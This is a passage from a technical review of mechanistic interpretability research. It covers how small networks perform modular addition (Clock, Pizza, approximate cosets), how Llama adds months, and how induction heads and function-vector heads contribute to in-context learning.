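McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one method, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder corresponds to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and the two cosets share only the number 10 in that range.

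A wave can pick out a coset too. With modulus 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so it has the same value for all numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 6. Because 67 is prime, modulus 67 has no such exact classes, but a wave of frequency 11 still has almost the same value for numbers six apart. McCracken and colleagues call a set of numbers that lie close together on such a wave an approximate coset. On their account, each frequency narrows the answer to an approximate coset, and only the right answer fits well at every frequency.

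McCracken and colleagues also proved that a few frequencies are enough. For modulus 59, their theorem implies that four randomly chosen frequencies have at least an even chance of putting the right answer more than 0.4 ahead of every wrong one. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the number in their trained networks grew the same way. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding used all the available frequencies, but adding either an embedding or a second hidden layer reduced the number to a handful, for reasons the researchers do not know.

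For their main test, they fitted each first-layer neuron with one wave in *a* plus one wave in *b* at the same frequency. When they replaced the neurons with these fits, the networks mostly kept their full accuracy. This held for transformers and for networks without attention, with one to four layers and across many training settings, though in the later layers of transformers they also had to allow waves in *a+b*. The test could have failed, so its success supports the claim that networks under both labels consist largely of single-frequency neurons.

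McCracken and colleagues' unification of Clock and Pizza can't show that the networks combine their waves by the same operations, and they do not claim that it does. They compare Clock and Pizza to two programs that carry out the same search with different data structures. Their abstract algorithm requires only that a network use a few frequencies, with phases that pick out different approximate cosets. Clock and Pizza both meet this requirement as originally described, so the unification is correct, but it does not settle most of what Zhong and colleagues were arguing about.

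### The same shape under both labels

In December 2025, much the same group made the stronger claim that Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*). They grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency and examined the shape that each group's combined inputs form over all pairs of numbers. The points would form a ring if attention had already added the angles, because only the sum would then matter, and would fill a disc if attention had averaged the embeddings.

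They proved that neurons made of one wave in *a* and one in *b* can produce only two shapes: a disc if the two waves always have the same phase, or a torus (the surface of a doughnut) in four dimensions if the phases are independent. They then downloaded a Clock and a Pizza network released by Zhong and colleagues. Both gave a disc, and two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variance. The torus appeared in a network without attention that receives the two embeddings side by side instead of added together.

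Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues repeated the comparison on 703 networks of each architecture, looking at which pair of numbers most activates each neuron. On a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, constant and ordinary attention were 0.02 to 0.03 apart, and each was 0.17 to 0.21 from the side-by-side network. They also recalculated Zhong and colleagues' two measures over all 205,379 combinations of *a*, *b* and *c*, and found that neither always separates the two kinds of attention.

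Some of their other results fit the claim less well. For gradient symmetricity, the distance between the two kinds of attention was 0.78, which they classify as a very strong difference. They also found that some first-layer neurons in networks with ordinary attention carry a wave in a+b as well as the separate waves in *a* and *b*. They attribute this extra wave to attention, which they describe as a weak non-linear layer. The theorem rules out the Clock ring only for neurons without the extra wave, so it is safer to conclude that the networks labelled Clock mostly average and also multiply a little, as the main network of 2023 seems to have done. The two papers share five authors, so the second is not independent confirmation of the first.

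Whether the networks run the same algorithm depends on what the description has to predict. McCracken and colleagues' account predicts roughly how many frequencies a network will use and explains why the wrong answers cancel, whatever kind of attention the network has. The disc describes the first layer of both kinds of network well, though not perfectly. But predicting which sums a network would get wrong after losing most of its circles requires the labels, because Model A failed at particular differences and Model B did not. An account in which attention multiplies is also false by construction for a network with constant attention. Universality therefore holds for the waves and, approximately, for their geometry, but not for every operation the networks perform on them.

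Researchers still use the older name, Clock. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) describes the standard transformer as running the Clock algorithm. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) also uses the name, and reports that three two-layer transformers, trained on addition modulo 53 from different seeds, all developed rotations as they generalised. However, such networks can differ in which rotations they use and how many.

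### The parallel dispute over permutations

A similar dispute arose over other operations. Modular addition is one example of what mathematicians call a group, and reordering a list is another. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that networks handle all finite groups as Clock handles addition, representing each element as a matrix and multiplying the matrices. The proposed formula explained 95 to 98 per cent of the variance in the logits for addition modulo 113, but only 46 to 68 per cent in three networks trained on the symmetries of a 59-sided polygon and 59 per cent in one trained on reorderings of five items. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the experiment for reorderings of five and six items in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They found neurons whose inputs were nearly constant on cosets. In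 one common type, a neuron fires only when the combined reordering cannot have a particular item in a particular position, and for five items 25 such checks are enough to identify the result. They concluded that it is "incredibly difficult" to be confident about interpretability results even in a setting this simple.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed. The networks do contain the matrices, which act by shuffling a small, fixed set of vectors that the network has learned. The reorderings that send one of these vectors to the same place form a coset, so each team had found part of the mechanism. Wu and colleagues tested their account by using it to prove how accurate each network must be. For reorderings of five items, the proof guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for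 only 45 per cent of the networks, in a third of the time needed to check every input. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. Wu and colleagues call their result a step towards unification. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that approximate cosets will appear for every group, but have not tested the groups between simple addition and permutations.

### Whether large language models add this way

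All these networks did only arithmetic. Large language models also represent weekdays and months on circles, but *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that the open language model Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by ordinary decimal addition rather than by moving halfway around a circle of twelve. The model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February.

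The main evidence comes from patching. Feucht and colleagues located the part of the residual stream that carries the sum and copied it from one prompt into another. When they copied it from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied it from the August question into an unrelated addition, the model output 14. Months questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, produced different numbers. The model gave the predicted sum in over 60 per cent of cases, if answers exactly 100 too high are counted as correct, and the intervention never made it output a month. Even when the model had answered a months question wrongly, patching recovered the correct sum 63 per cent of the time. In these cases, the model had apparently added correctly but failed to convert the sum into the right month.

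The circle of months also appears too late to do the adding. The two inputs combine in layer 18, but Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for the answer at the final position until layers 22 to 25.

The addition does involve waves, but their periods suit decimal numbers: 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for these waves on plain addition and used them to steer answers about months, weekdays and hours. The steering worked only when the signal was ten times its normal strength, so other parts of the model probably affect the answer too. They traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's MLP. Switching these neurons off cut accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 per cent, compared with 86 per cent when all the other neurons in the MLP were switched off instead.

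The 28 neurons fall into clusters, one for each period. Each cluster produces a vector whose angle gives the sum modulo that period. As in the small networks, combining the periods narrows down the answer. When Feucht and colleagues switched off just the two neurons that track whether the sum is odd or even, probability moved to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

Each of Llama's neurons multiplies two separate readings of the residual stream, so it directly computes the kind of product that Clock requires and that the ReLU layers in the small networks have to approximate. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, when the question concerns months, weekdays or hours, one reading responds to the starting point and the other to the number of steps.

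The Fourier account therefore partly applies to this model. Llama adds using waves with several periods, but it doesn't do modular addition in one step as the small networks do, and it fails when asked directly for sums modulo 7, 12 or 24. Feucht and colleagues studied one model and only questions that count forwards, and they did not work out how the model's later layers turn 14 into February.

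## Induction heads as a copying circuit

Text tends to repeat itself. If an article mentions "Mayor Okafor", "Okafor" will probably follow the next "Mayor" too. An induction head predicts these repeats. Given the token sequence A B ... A, it raises the logit of B. This works for any tokens A and B, so a model can repeat a pair that never occurred in its training data. Researchers found induction heads early on in ordinary language models as well as toy ones, whereas they know the circular algorithms for addition mostly from toy networks.

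### How two heads copy a pattern

The circuit needs two attention heads in different layers. Take the sequence "red fox saw a red", where the next token should be "fox". The earlier head, called a previous-token head, attends from every position to the one before it and adds a copy of that token to the residual stream. The later head, the induction head proper, compares the current token with these copies:

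| Position | Token | Copy added by the earlier head | Match with the current "red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | none | no |
| 2 | fox | red | yes |
| 3 | saw | fox | no |
| 4 | a | saw | no |
| 5 | red (current) | a | no |

Only position 2 matches, so the induction head attends there. It copies "fox" to the current position in a form that the unembedding turns into a higher logit for "fox".

In symbols, let e(j) be the embedding of the token at position j, and M the matrix through which the previous-token head copies. If one leaves out all other components, the stream at position j after the earlier head is

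x(j) = e(j) + M·e(j−1)

The induction head multiplies x(i), at the current position i, by a matrix Q to get the query, and multiplies x(j) by a matrix K to get the key at position j. The attention score is the product of query and key. Multiplying it out gives four terms, of which the circuit needs one:

(Q·e(i)) · (K·M·e(j−1))

Training has to shape the matrices so that this term is large when the current token matches the token before position j. In this basic version, the key depends on the earlier head's output, while the query needs only the current token's embedding. The token at position j, "fox", does not appear in the term and affects only the value, which determines what the head copies.

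A single layer can't do this, because its heads score "fox" from the embeddings of "fox" and the current token, and neither records that "red" came before "fox". As expected, Olsson and colleagues found no induction heads in their standard one-layer models.

A different circuit can produce the same behaviour. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a circuit in which the earlier head attends from the current "red" to the first "red" and copies that token's position number. The induction head then uses this number, shifted forward by one, in its query, so it attends to position 2. The circuit works only if the residual stream contains position numbers, which it does in GPT-2 but not in the Anthropic models.

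### The induction score

Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour because weights are hard to trace through MLPs. The definition uses repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which tokens usually follow each other doesn't help predict the next one. On these sequences, an induction head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, which they call prefix matching. Its output must also raise the logit of the token it attends to.

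The induction score measures prefix matching. For n random tokens repeated twice, let a(i, j) be the share of its attention that the head gives to position j from position i. The score is the average share on the correct position over the second copy:

score = (1/n) · Σ a(i, i − n + 1), for i from n + 1 to 2n

The sequence K R M T K R M T repeats a block of four tokens. From the second K, at position 5, the correct target is the first R, at position 2. From positions 6, 7 and 8, the targets are positions 3, 4 and 5. A head that gives these four targets 0.9, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.7 of its attention scores the average, 0.85. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all positions up to the current one scores 0.16. This baseline falls as the repeated block gets longer, to 0.027 for 25 tokens and about 0.011 for a little over 60. Olsson and colleagues used 25 tokens repeated four times and averaged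 over ten such sequences.

A high prefix-matching score alone does not make a head an induction head. In their models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that did well on prefix matching but had negative copying scores. Heads that do copy may copy single tokens or whole words. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* describes a test that patches a head's output into new text. If the head raises the probability of both the next copied token and the one after it, it probably carries a whole word.

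### Checking the weights

Behavioural tests show that a head copies, but not how. The first evidence for the circuit came from weights. In 2021 an Anthropic team, including several members of the later induction-heads group, analysed a two-layer transformer without MLPs. They multiplied the matrices along the path from the previous-token head to the induction head's attention, which gives one matrix that scores every pair of tokens. This matrix should have mostly positive eigenvalues (the factors by which a matrix stretches certain directions) if the head matches tokens with themselves, and the matrix from the attended token to the logits should too if the head copies.

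Olsson and colleagues (2022) reported that all the induction heads in those small models passed both checks, and that the weight measure and the behavioural score agree well in small attention-only models. They couldn't repeat the analysis in models with MLPs, so a high induction score in a large model is good evidence of the behaviour but only indirect evidence of the circuit.

The 2021 analysis also contained a programming error in its measure of which heads feed into which. The corrected measure still showed the link from the previous-token head, but it also showed that two of the induction heads used a head that attends to the last several tokens.

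In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues at ETH Zürich confirmed the basic circuit in a transformer they trained to recall the label that had followed an item. The transformer had two attention layers with one head each. The researchers multiplied out its weights for all 32 tokens and 32 positions and found that a single diagonal pattern dominated each layer's matrix. In these patterns, the first layer attends to the previous position, the second matches the current token against what the first retrieved, and the output layer returns the token that the second retrieved. Because the matrices determine the network's answer to every possible input, the check did not depend on the choice of test sequences.

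### How common the heads are

Olsson and colleagues studied transformers that included a full-scale series, from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion. Induction heads formed abruptly in all of these, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The models became better at using long contexts in the same window, which led to the separate claim that induction heads explain in-context learning. However, Olsson and colleagues had only one training run per model, and models trained on the same dataset saw it in the same order. For the larger models, they had only 14 or 15 snapshots, too few to time the change precisely. Trott's later comparison of training runs partly addresses the lack of repeated runs, because previous-token attention, the first half of the circuit, emerged at a similar point in nearly all of them.

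The heads' location is less consistent. In the small attention-only models they formed in the last layer, but in the 24-layer and 40-layer models most formed in the first half of the network.

Researchers outside Anthropic have found the same behaviour in models that Anthropic did not train. Tom Lieberum applied the behavioural definition to GPT-2 and GPT-Neo and found likely induction heads, mostly from the middle layers onwards. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) scored every head in eight small open models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families. The best head in each model scored between 0.869 and 0.978, against a chance level of about 0.011. Picking the best of several hundred heads inflates the score somewhat, but cannot plausibly explain so large a gap.

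Saldaña Ulloa then switched off the top-scoring head in each model and measured how well the model completed copied sequences. For comparison, Saldaña Ulloa repeated the test with 24 random heads, switched off one at a time. Losing the top head had a significantly larger effect than losing a random one in only three of the eight models.

### Redundant heads

One explanation is that other induction heads take over, as the backup name-mover heads do in GPT-2 Small. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues studied this in a two-layer attention-only transformer in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024). Each prompt contained pictures of two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a picture of one of the two characters again. The labels changed at random from prompt to prompt, so the network had to copy the right one from the context. It reached 99.99 per cent accuracy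 and also did well on characters it had not seen in training.

Many of the eight heads in the second layer became induction heads. Removing any one of them barely changed accuracy, except for the strongest, whose removal lowered it by about one percentage point. Singh and colleagues then switched off all the second-layer heads but one. The strongest head alone still reached 98 per cent accuracy, and the other seven together did about as well. The heads' contributions add up, and most of the heads are not needed for the task.

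This redundancy would explain why Saldaña Ulloa's ablations had weak effects, though nobody has shown that it does in those models. The spare heads may still help during training. When Singh and colleagues allowed the network only one second-layer head from the start, it learned the task whichever head they chose, but more slowly. In the full network, three previous-token heads in the first layer fed several induction heads in the second, so the standard description of a pair of heads is the smallest version of the circuit, and a network may contain more.

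### Testing the circuit by causal scrubbing

Under the standard description, an induction head's queries and values come only from the embeddings, and its keys only from the previous-token head. Redwood Research tested this with causal scrubbing, which replaces every activation that an explanation treats as irrelevant with one from an unrelated text. If the explanation is right, the model should do no worse.

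*causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies the method to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, two of them induction heads. The Redwood team measured the loss only after tokens for which induction tends to be useful. It was 0.160 normally and 0.213 when the induction heads received unrelated text. They scored each explanation by how much of this difference it recovers:

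share recovered = (0.213 − loss under scrubbing) / 0.053

They scrubbed the inputs to the queries, keys and values separately and then all at once, and amended the explanation step by step:

| Explanation | Queries | Keys | Values | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard circuit | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average attention of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
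| Adds heads that attend to copies of the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Adds exceptions in the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The biggest error in the standard circuit concerns the queries. Other first-layer heads change the current token's representation before it reaches the induction head, which depends on these changes. The induction head also uses more than one preceding token, perhaps because a match on two tokens in a row is a better sign of repetition. Finally, a previous-token head does not always attend to the previous token. For instance, after an apostrophe that takes up two tokens, it may attend to the word before the apostrophe.

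An earlier test by Adam Scherlis, also at Redwood, had supported the standard circuit more strongly. Replacing a previous-token head's attention pattern with perfect attention to the previous token recovered 99 per cent of the loss caused by removing the head. For an induction head, an idealised pattern of exact matches recovered about 65 per cent, and adding two-token matches recovered another 10 percentage points. But Scherlis fixed only one head's attention pattern at a time, whereas causal scrubbing restricted all the induction heads' inputs together.

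The 35 per cent result means that the standard circuit is incomplete, although the induction heads still copy. When the Redwood team asked some of the people who had proposed the circuit to guess the figures beforehand, their guesses were roughly right. The 89 per cent deserves some caution because the team adjusted the explanation to fit one small model, and the share recovered falls when they measure it on all tokens instead of the selected ones.

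### How the circuit forms in training

Neither head seems much use without the other, so it is puzzling that training finds the circuit at all. The network studied by Singh and colleagues first got stuck at 50 per cent accuracy, guessing between the two labels in the prompt, and then improved suddenly. They held selected activations fixed throughout training to find out which parts the jump depended on. They identified three subcircuits that each develop smoothly and whose interaction may cause the jump. One copies the label to the output, a step that earlier researchers had often assumed to be easy.

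Muşat and colleagues proved which parts emerge first in a simplified case. Their prompts contain N items, each followed by its label, and then one of the items again. They simplified the transformer so that each layer's output stays separate from the earlier vectors instead of being added to them. They assumed that all weights start at zero, that each training step uses the full range of possible data, and that the data favour no direction over another. Under these conditions, 19 numbers are enough to describe the weights throughout training, however large the network. A network with vectors of length 64, for example, has 114,688 weights.

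In experiments, only three of the 19 numbers became large. The first controls how strongly each label attends to the item before it, the second how strongly the repeated item attends to the matching label, and the third how strongly the network outputs the retrieved label. Together they make up an induction head. Networks in which only these three could change learned in much the same way, and slightly faster.

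A second proof, which allows only these three numbers to change and makes further assumptions about the inputs, shows that they always emerge in reverse order of use. Output emerges first. Untrained attention spreads evenly, so the second layer retrieves an average of everything in the prompt, and outputting that average is better than outputting nothing because it contains some of the right label. Matching emerges second, and it can start because even the untrained first layer gives each label a faint trace of its item. Once matching works, a stronger trace helps a great deal, so the first layer quickly learns to attend to the previous position. The plateau in Singh and colleagues' network looks like the first of these stages.

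The order may be different in language models, where attending to the previous token can help with other predictions long before an induction head exists to use it. The proof also establishes that output emerges in a time proportional to N, but the complete head takes a time proportional to N², so doubling the number of pairs roughly quadruples the training needed for the complete head. Muşat and colleagues suggest that this could explain an earlier finding that models learn from context more readily when items occur in clusters, because clustering shortens the distance between repetitions.

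## Whether induction heads explain in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues hypothesized that induction heads might be "the mechanism for the actual majority of all in-context learning" in large transformers. Their hypothesis covers literal copying and also circuits that work in a similar way but match approximately. If A′ B′ occurred earlier and the current token A resembles A′, such a circuit predicts a B that resembles B′. A head of this kind could help with translation by attending to the next word of the original sentence and raising the logit of its translation.

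### Two measures of in-context learning

The answer depends partly on what one counts as in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than near its start:

token-loss difference = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defines the in-context learning score as a model's loss at the 500th token minus its loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. With the sign reversed, so that a higher score means more in-context learning, the score rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 when induction heads formed, and then stayed level. Because loss is the negative natural logarithm of the right token's probability, a difference of 0.4 means that this probability is typically about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th.

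Most other researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning. They put a few solved examples in the prompt and count how often the model solves a new one. After "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:", the model should answer "Lima". A head that only copies can't supply this answer, because "Lima" isn't in the prompt.

Olsson and colleagues knew of both meanings of in-context learning. They chose the token-loss difference because it is more general, but conceded that it does not isolate particular abilities. The difference settled near 0.4 in models of very different sizes, although larger models are usually better at few-shot tasks. This was an early sign that the two measures might diverge.

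### The original evidence and how its authors graded it

Olsson and colleagues gave six arguments and graded each one by type of model. For the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning, the grades were:

| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and in-context learning appear together | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Changing the architecture shifts both | Medium | Medium | Weak |
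| Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong | Medium | No test |
| Some heads also do more abstract tasks | None | None | Plausibility |
| The weights explain the mechanism | Weak | None | None |
| Large models resemble small ones | None | None | Analogy |

The first argument is that more than 75 per cent of the final token-loss difference appeared in the short window when induction heads formed. The models' predictions also changed as one would expect from copying. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "The Dursleys" when the name came up again, but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier occurrences of "Mrs".

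For the second argument, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that each attention head could mix the key at one position with the key at the position before:

new key at *j* = s · key at *j* + (1 − s) · key at *j* − 1

where training sets s, a number between 0 and 1, for each head. The altered key contains information about the previous token, so a single layer can now do what normally takes two. One-layer models, which had hardly improved with context before, now did so, and models with more layers improved earlier than usual. This is good evidence that induction is enough to produce the jump, but a large model may also have other mechanisms.

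The ablations were the strongest evidence. When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small models without MLPs, nearly all of the token-loss difference disappeared. For models with MLPs, they called the same evidence "only suggestive", because some in-context learning could come from attention heads and MLPs working together. They did not ablate their full-scale models.

The case that induction heads explain in-context learning in large models therefore relied on timing, resemblance and a few examples. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found heads that passed the copying test on random tokens and also matched more abstract patterns. One handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and the second an animal or a fruit. At the colon of a new line, the head put about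 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines with the same combination.

Olsson and colleagues also raised the most serious alternative themselves, which is that the models may learn at that moment to combine heads across layers in general, making induction heads and several other mechanisms possible at once. They noted that a constant score doesn't prove that the mechanism behind it stays the same, and they considered their argument stronger for the jump than for the end of training.

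### Ablations in larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ran the test that was missing for larger models, but measured few-shot accuracy. They ranked all heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B by prefix matching and replaced the outputs of the top 1 or 3 per cent with averages, which is about 10 or 31 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen heads, taking the same number from each layer.

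Some tasks required the model to label strings of letters "Foo" if they followed a pattern, such as X H X H, and "Bar" if they did not. Others required it to tell pairs like "grape shark" (fruit, animal) from pairs like "couch soldier" (furniture, profession). With ten examples in the prompt, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% | Top 3% removed | Random 3% |
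|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, repeated letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2, repeated letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

Guessing would score 50 per cent, so Llama without 3 per cent of its heads could hardly recognise repeated letters. The word-pair task also tested approximate matching, because Crosbie and Shutova never gave an example that shared a word with the question.

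On ordinary language tasks, the measure was the gain from examples, that is, ten-shot accuracy minus accuracy without examples. Removing the top 1 per cent of heads in Llama cut this gain by 63.8 per cent on a test of whether sentences are subjective, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8 per cent. On film reviews, the model did worse with examples than without. On a hate-speech task, however, removing the top heads had no more effect than removing random ones.

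In a further test, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place and only stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. Llama's accuracy on repeated letters fell to 65.3 per cent, nearly as far as when they removed the top 1 per cent of heads. In InternLM2, blocking the pattern in 3 per cent of the heads usually did more damage than removing the heads. The matching pattern itself therefore seems to matter, at least on these artificial tasks, the only ones they used for this test.

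Two later studies agree that models need induction heads to retrieve information from the prompt. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) built random sequences in which the same token has different continuations depending on the surrounding block, much as context determines whether "Antonio" or "Francisco" follows "San". Some induction heads in later layers learned from the prompt which earlier continuation to attend to. Removing all induction heads reduced the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance and severely impaired the 3-billion-parameter model. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

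They also found part of the mechanism. When they removed one previous-token head from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, an induction head in the next layer still attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one, but mostly in the wrong blocks. This supports the view that induction heads can do more than match a single token, as Olsson and colleagues had suspected.

*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) tested how models use the order of words in a prompt. The researchers gave models with 7 to 9 billion parameters 500 random words, then repeated one from the middle. Most models gave the highest probability to the word that had followed it in the list. Removing 100 induction heads greatly reduced this preference, while removing random heads usually strengthened it. In Llama and Qwen models, removing induction heads also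 hurt performance more than removing random heads did when the task was to reproduce lists of 14 letters from examples.

Even copying does not depend on attention alone. Saldaña Ulloa removed the top induction head from each of eight small models and, separately, the MLP in the same layer. Removing the MLP had a similar or larger effect on copying. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head. A whole MLP is a much bigger part of the network than one head, so the comparison doesn't show that MLPs do the copying, but it does show that we can't infer much about a head's share of the whole computation from its importance for copying.

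In all these tests, the right answer, or at least the right label, is already in the prompt. The tests support the claim that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but they can't show that the same heads account for most of it when a model has to produce something new.

### Function-vector heads

By 2024, two other teams had found a different mechanism for few-shot learning. Some attention heads carry a function vector, which is a compact summary of the task, such as "name the capital". If researchers add this vector to the residual stream, the model does the task even when the prompt has no useful examples.

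Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find the function-vector heads, they first averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task. They then shuffled the answers in new prompts, so that the examples no longer showed the task, and inserted the average from one head at a time:

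function-vector score = P(right answer, with the head's average inserted) − P(right answer, without it)

where P is the probability that the model gives the right answer after the shuffled examples. A high score means that the head's output alone tells the rest of the model a good deal about the task. In most of the models, adding together the averages from the top 2 per cent of heads restored most of the accuracy lost to shuffling.

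Few heads were in the top 2 per cent for both induction and function-vector scores. In seven of the 12 models, none were, and in the other five, 5 to 15 per cent of the top induction heads were also top function-vector heads. But the scores correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors.

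The correlation between heads' induction and function-vector scores can confound an ablation study. Pythia 6.9B has 1,024 heads, so its top 2 per cent by function-vector score are about 20 heads. Removing the top 10 per cent by induction score, about 102 heads, will probably also remove many of those 20. A drop in accuracy could then come from the missing function vectors.

Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated their ablations with what they call exclusion. When they removed induction heads, they skipped any that also ranked in the top 2 per cent for function vectors and removed the next in the ranking instead. When they removed function-vector heads, they skipped the top induction heads in the same way.

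Without exclusion, removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random ones, and the damage approached that from removing function-vector heads as more heads were removed. With exclusion, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still did substantial harm, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size. The two kinds of head mattered about equally only in the smallest model, which had 70 million parameters.

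The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them by their effect on few-shot answers but selected induction heads by their attention to random tokens. They limited this advantage by scoring the heads on 26 tasks and measuring the effect of removing them on 19 others. The difference in selection alone seems unlikely to explain why removing induction heads did no more damage than removing random heads.

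Their result also affects how to read Crosbie and Shutova's ablations, whose random controls came from the right layers but were not matched for function-vector scores. Part of the damage may therefore come from heads that serve as both induction and function-vector heads. The blocking test still suggests that the induction pattern helps models label patterns. The studies contradict each other only if one takes labelling with "Foo" and "Bar" to represent few-shot learning in general.

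### Why the two measures give different answers

Yin and Steinhardt found the opposite for the token-loss difference. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced it more than removing function-vector heads did, though the gap was smaller in larger models.

In October 2026, Kapl, Maile and colleagues found the same split in three models of the 3-billion-parameter class (*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*). One was an ordinary transformer, another had grown from four layers to 36 during training by copying layers, and the third ran a block of eight layers twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads did more harm to few-shot performance, while removing induction heads did more to the token-loss difference. This is an independent replication, since the paper shares no author with the 2025 study.

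Kapl and colleagues also removed 9 per cent of the heads and measured how much predictions worsened at each position in texts of 4,096 tokens. Apart from the first few tokens, removing function-vector heads did more harm early in the text than removing induction heads, and that harm then stayed roughly level. The harm from removing induction heads grew with position. Late in the text, it exceeded the harm from removing function-vector heads in the grown and looped models, but not in the ordinary transformer.

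This explains how a group of heads can matter more for prediction and yet less for the token-loss difference. The score changes only if the damage is uneven:

fall in the score = rise in loss at the 500th token − rise in loss at the 50th token

The token-loss difference measures what a model gains from a longer context, so it misses mechanisms that help equally throughout. If removing function-vector heads raised the loss by 0.5 at both the 50th and the 500th token, the difference would not change. If removing induction heads raised the loss by only 0.1 at the 50th token and 0.3 at the 500th, the difference would fall by 0.2. These figures are invented, but the curves have this general shape.

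### Training with more copying, or with less

Ablations show what a finished model uses, but not what it needed in order to learn. Two teams changed the training instead.

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to encourage induction by mixing short copying exercises into the ordinary training text of models with 130 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. Each exercise consisted of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. At the start of training, an exercise preceded about half of the texts, and this share fell steadily to zero. Models of the same size all received the same amount of computation, so the exercises replaced some ordinary text.

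At the two smaller sizes, models trained with copying exercises had induction heads two or three layers earlier in the network than models trained only on ordinary text. At the largest size, the model trained only on ordinary text had the earlier and stronger induction heads. The exercises did not reliably improve few-shot learning. Average scores on 14 standard benchmarks barely changed, for example from 23.6 to 23.9 per cent at 500 million parameters. On 19 simpler few-shot tasks, the 1-billion-parameter model did best without the exercises.

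Sabry and Belz then removed the top induction heads in each layer and measured the relative change in accuracy on the simpler tasks:

| Parameters | Ordinary text: induction heads | Ordinary text: random heads | With copying: induction heads | With copying: random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 500 million | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

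The models trained with copying exercises depended less on their top induction heads, perhaps because they had more spare ones. A high induction score is therefore a poor guide to how much a model relies on a head. The damage in the ordinary models agrees with Crosbie and Shutova's results, but Sabry and Belz did not exclude function-vector heads. The 17 per cent rise after a random ablation also suggests that the smallest model's figures are noisy.

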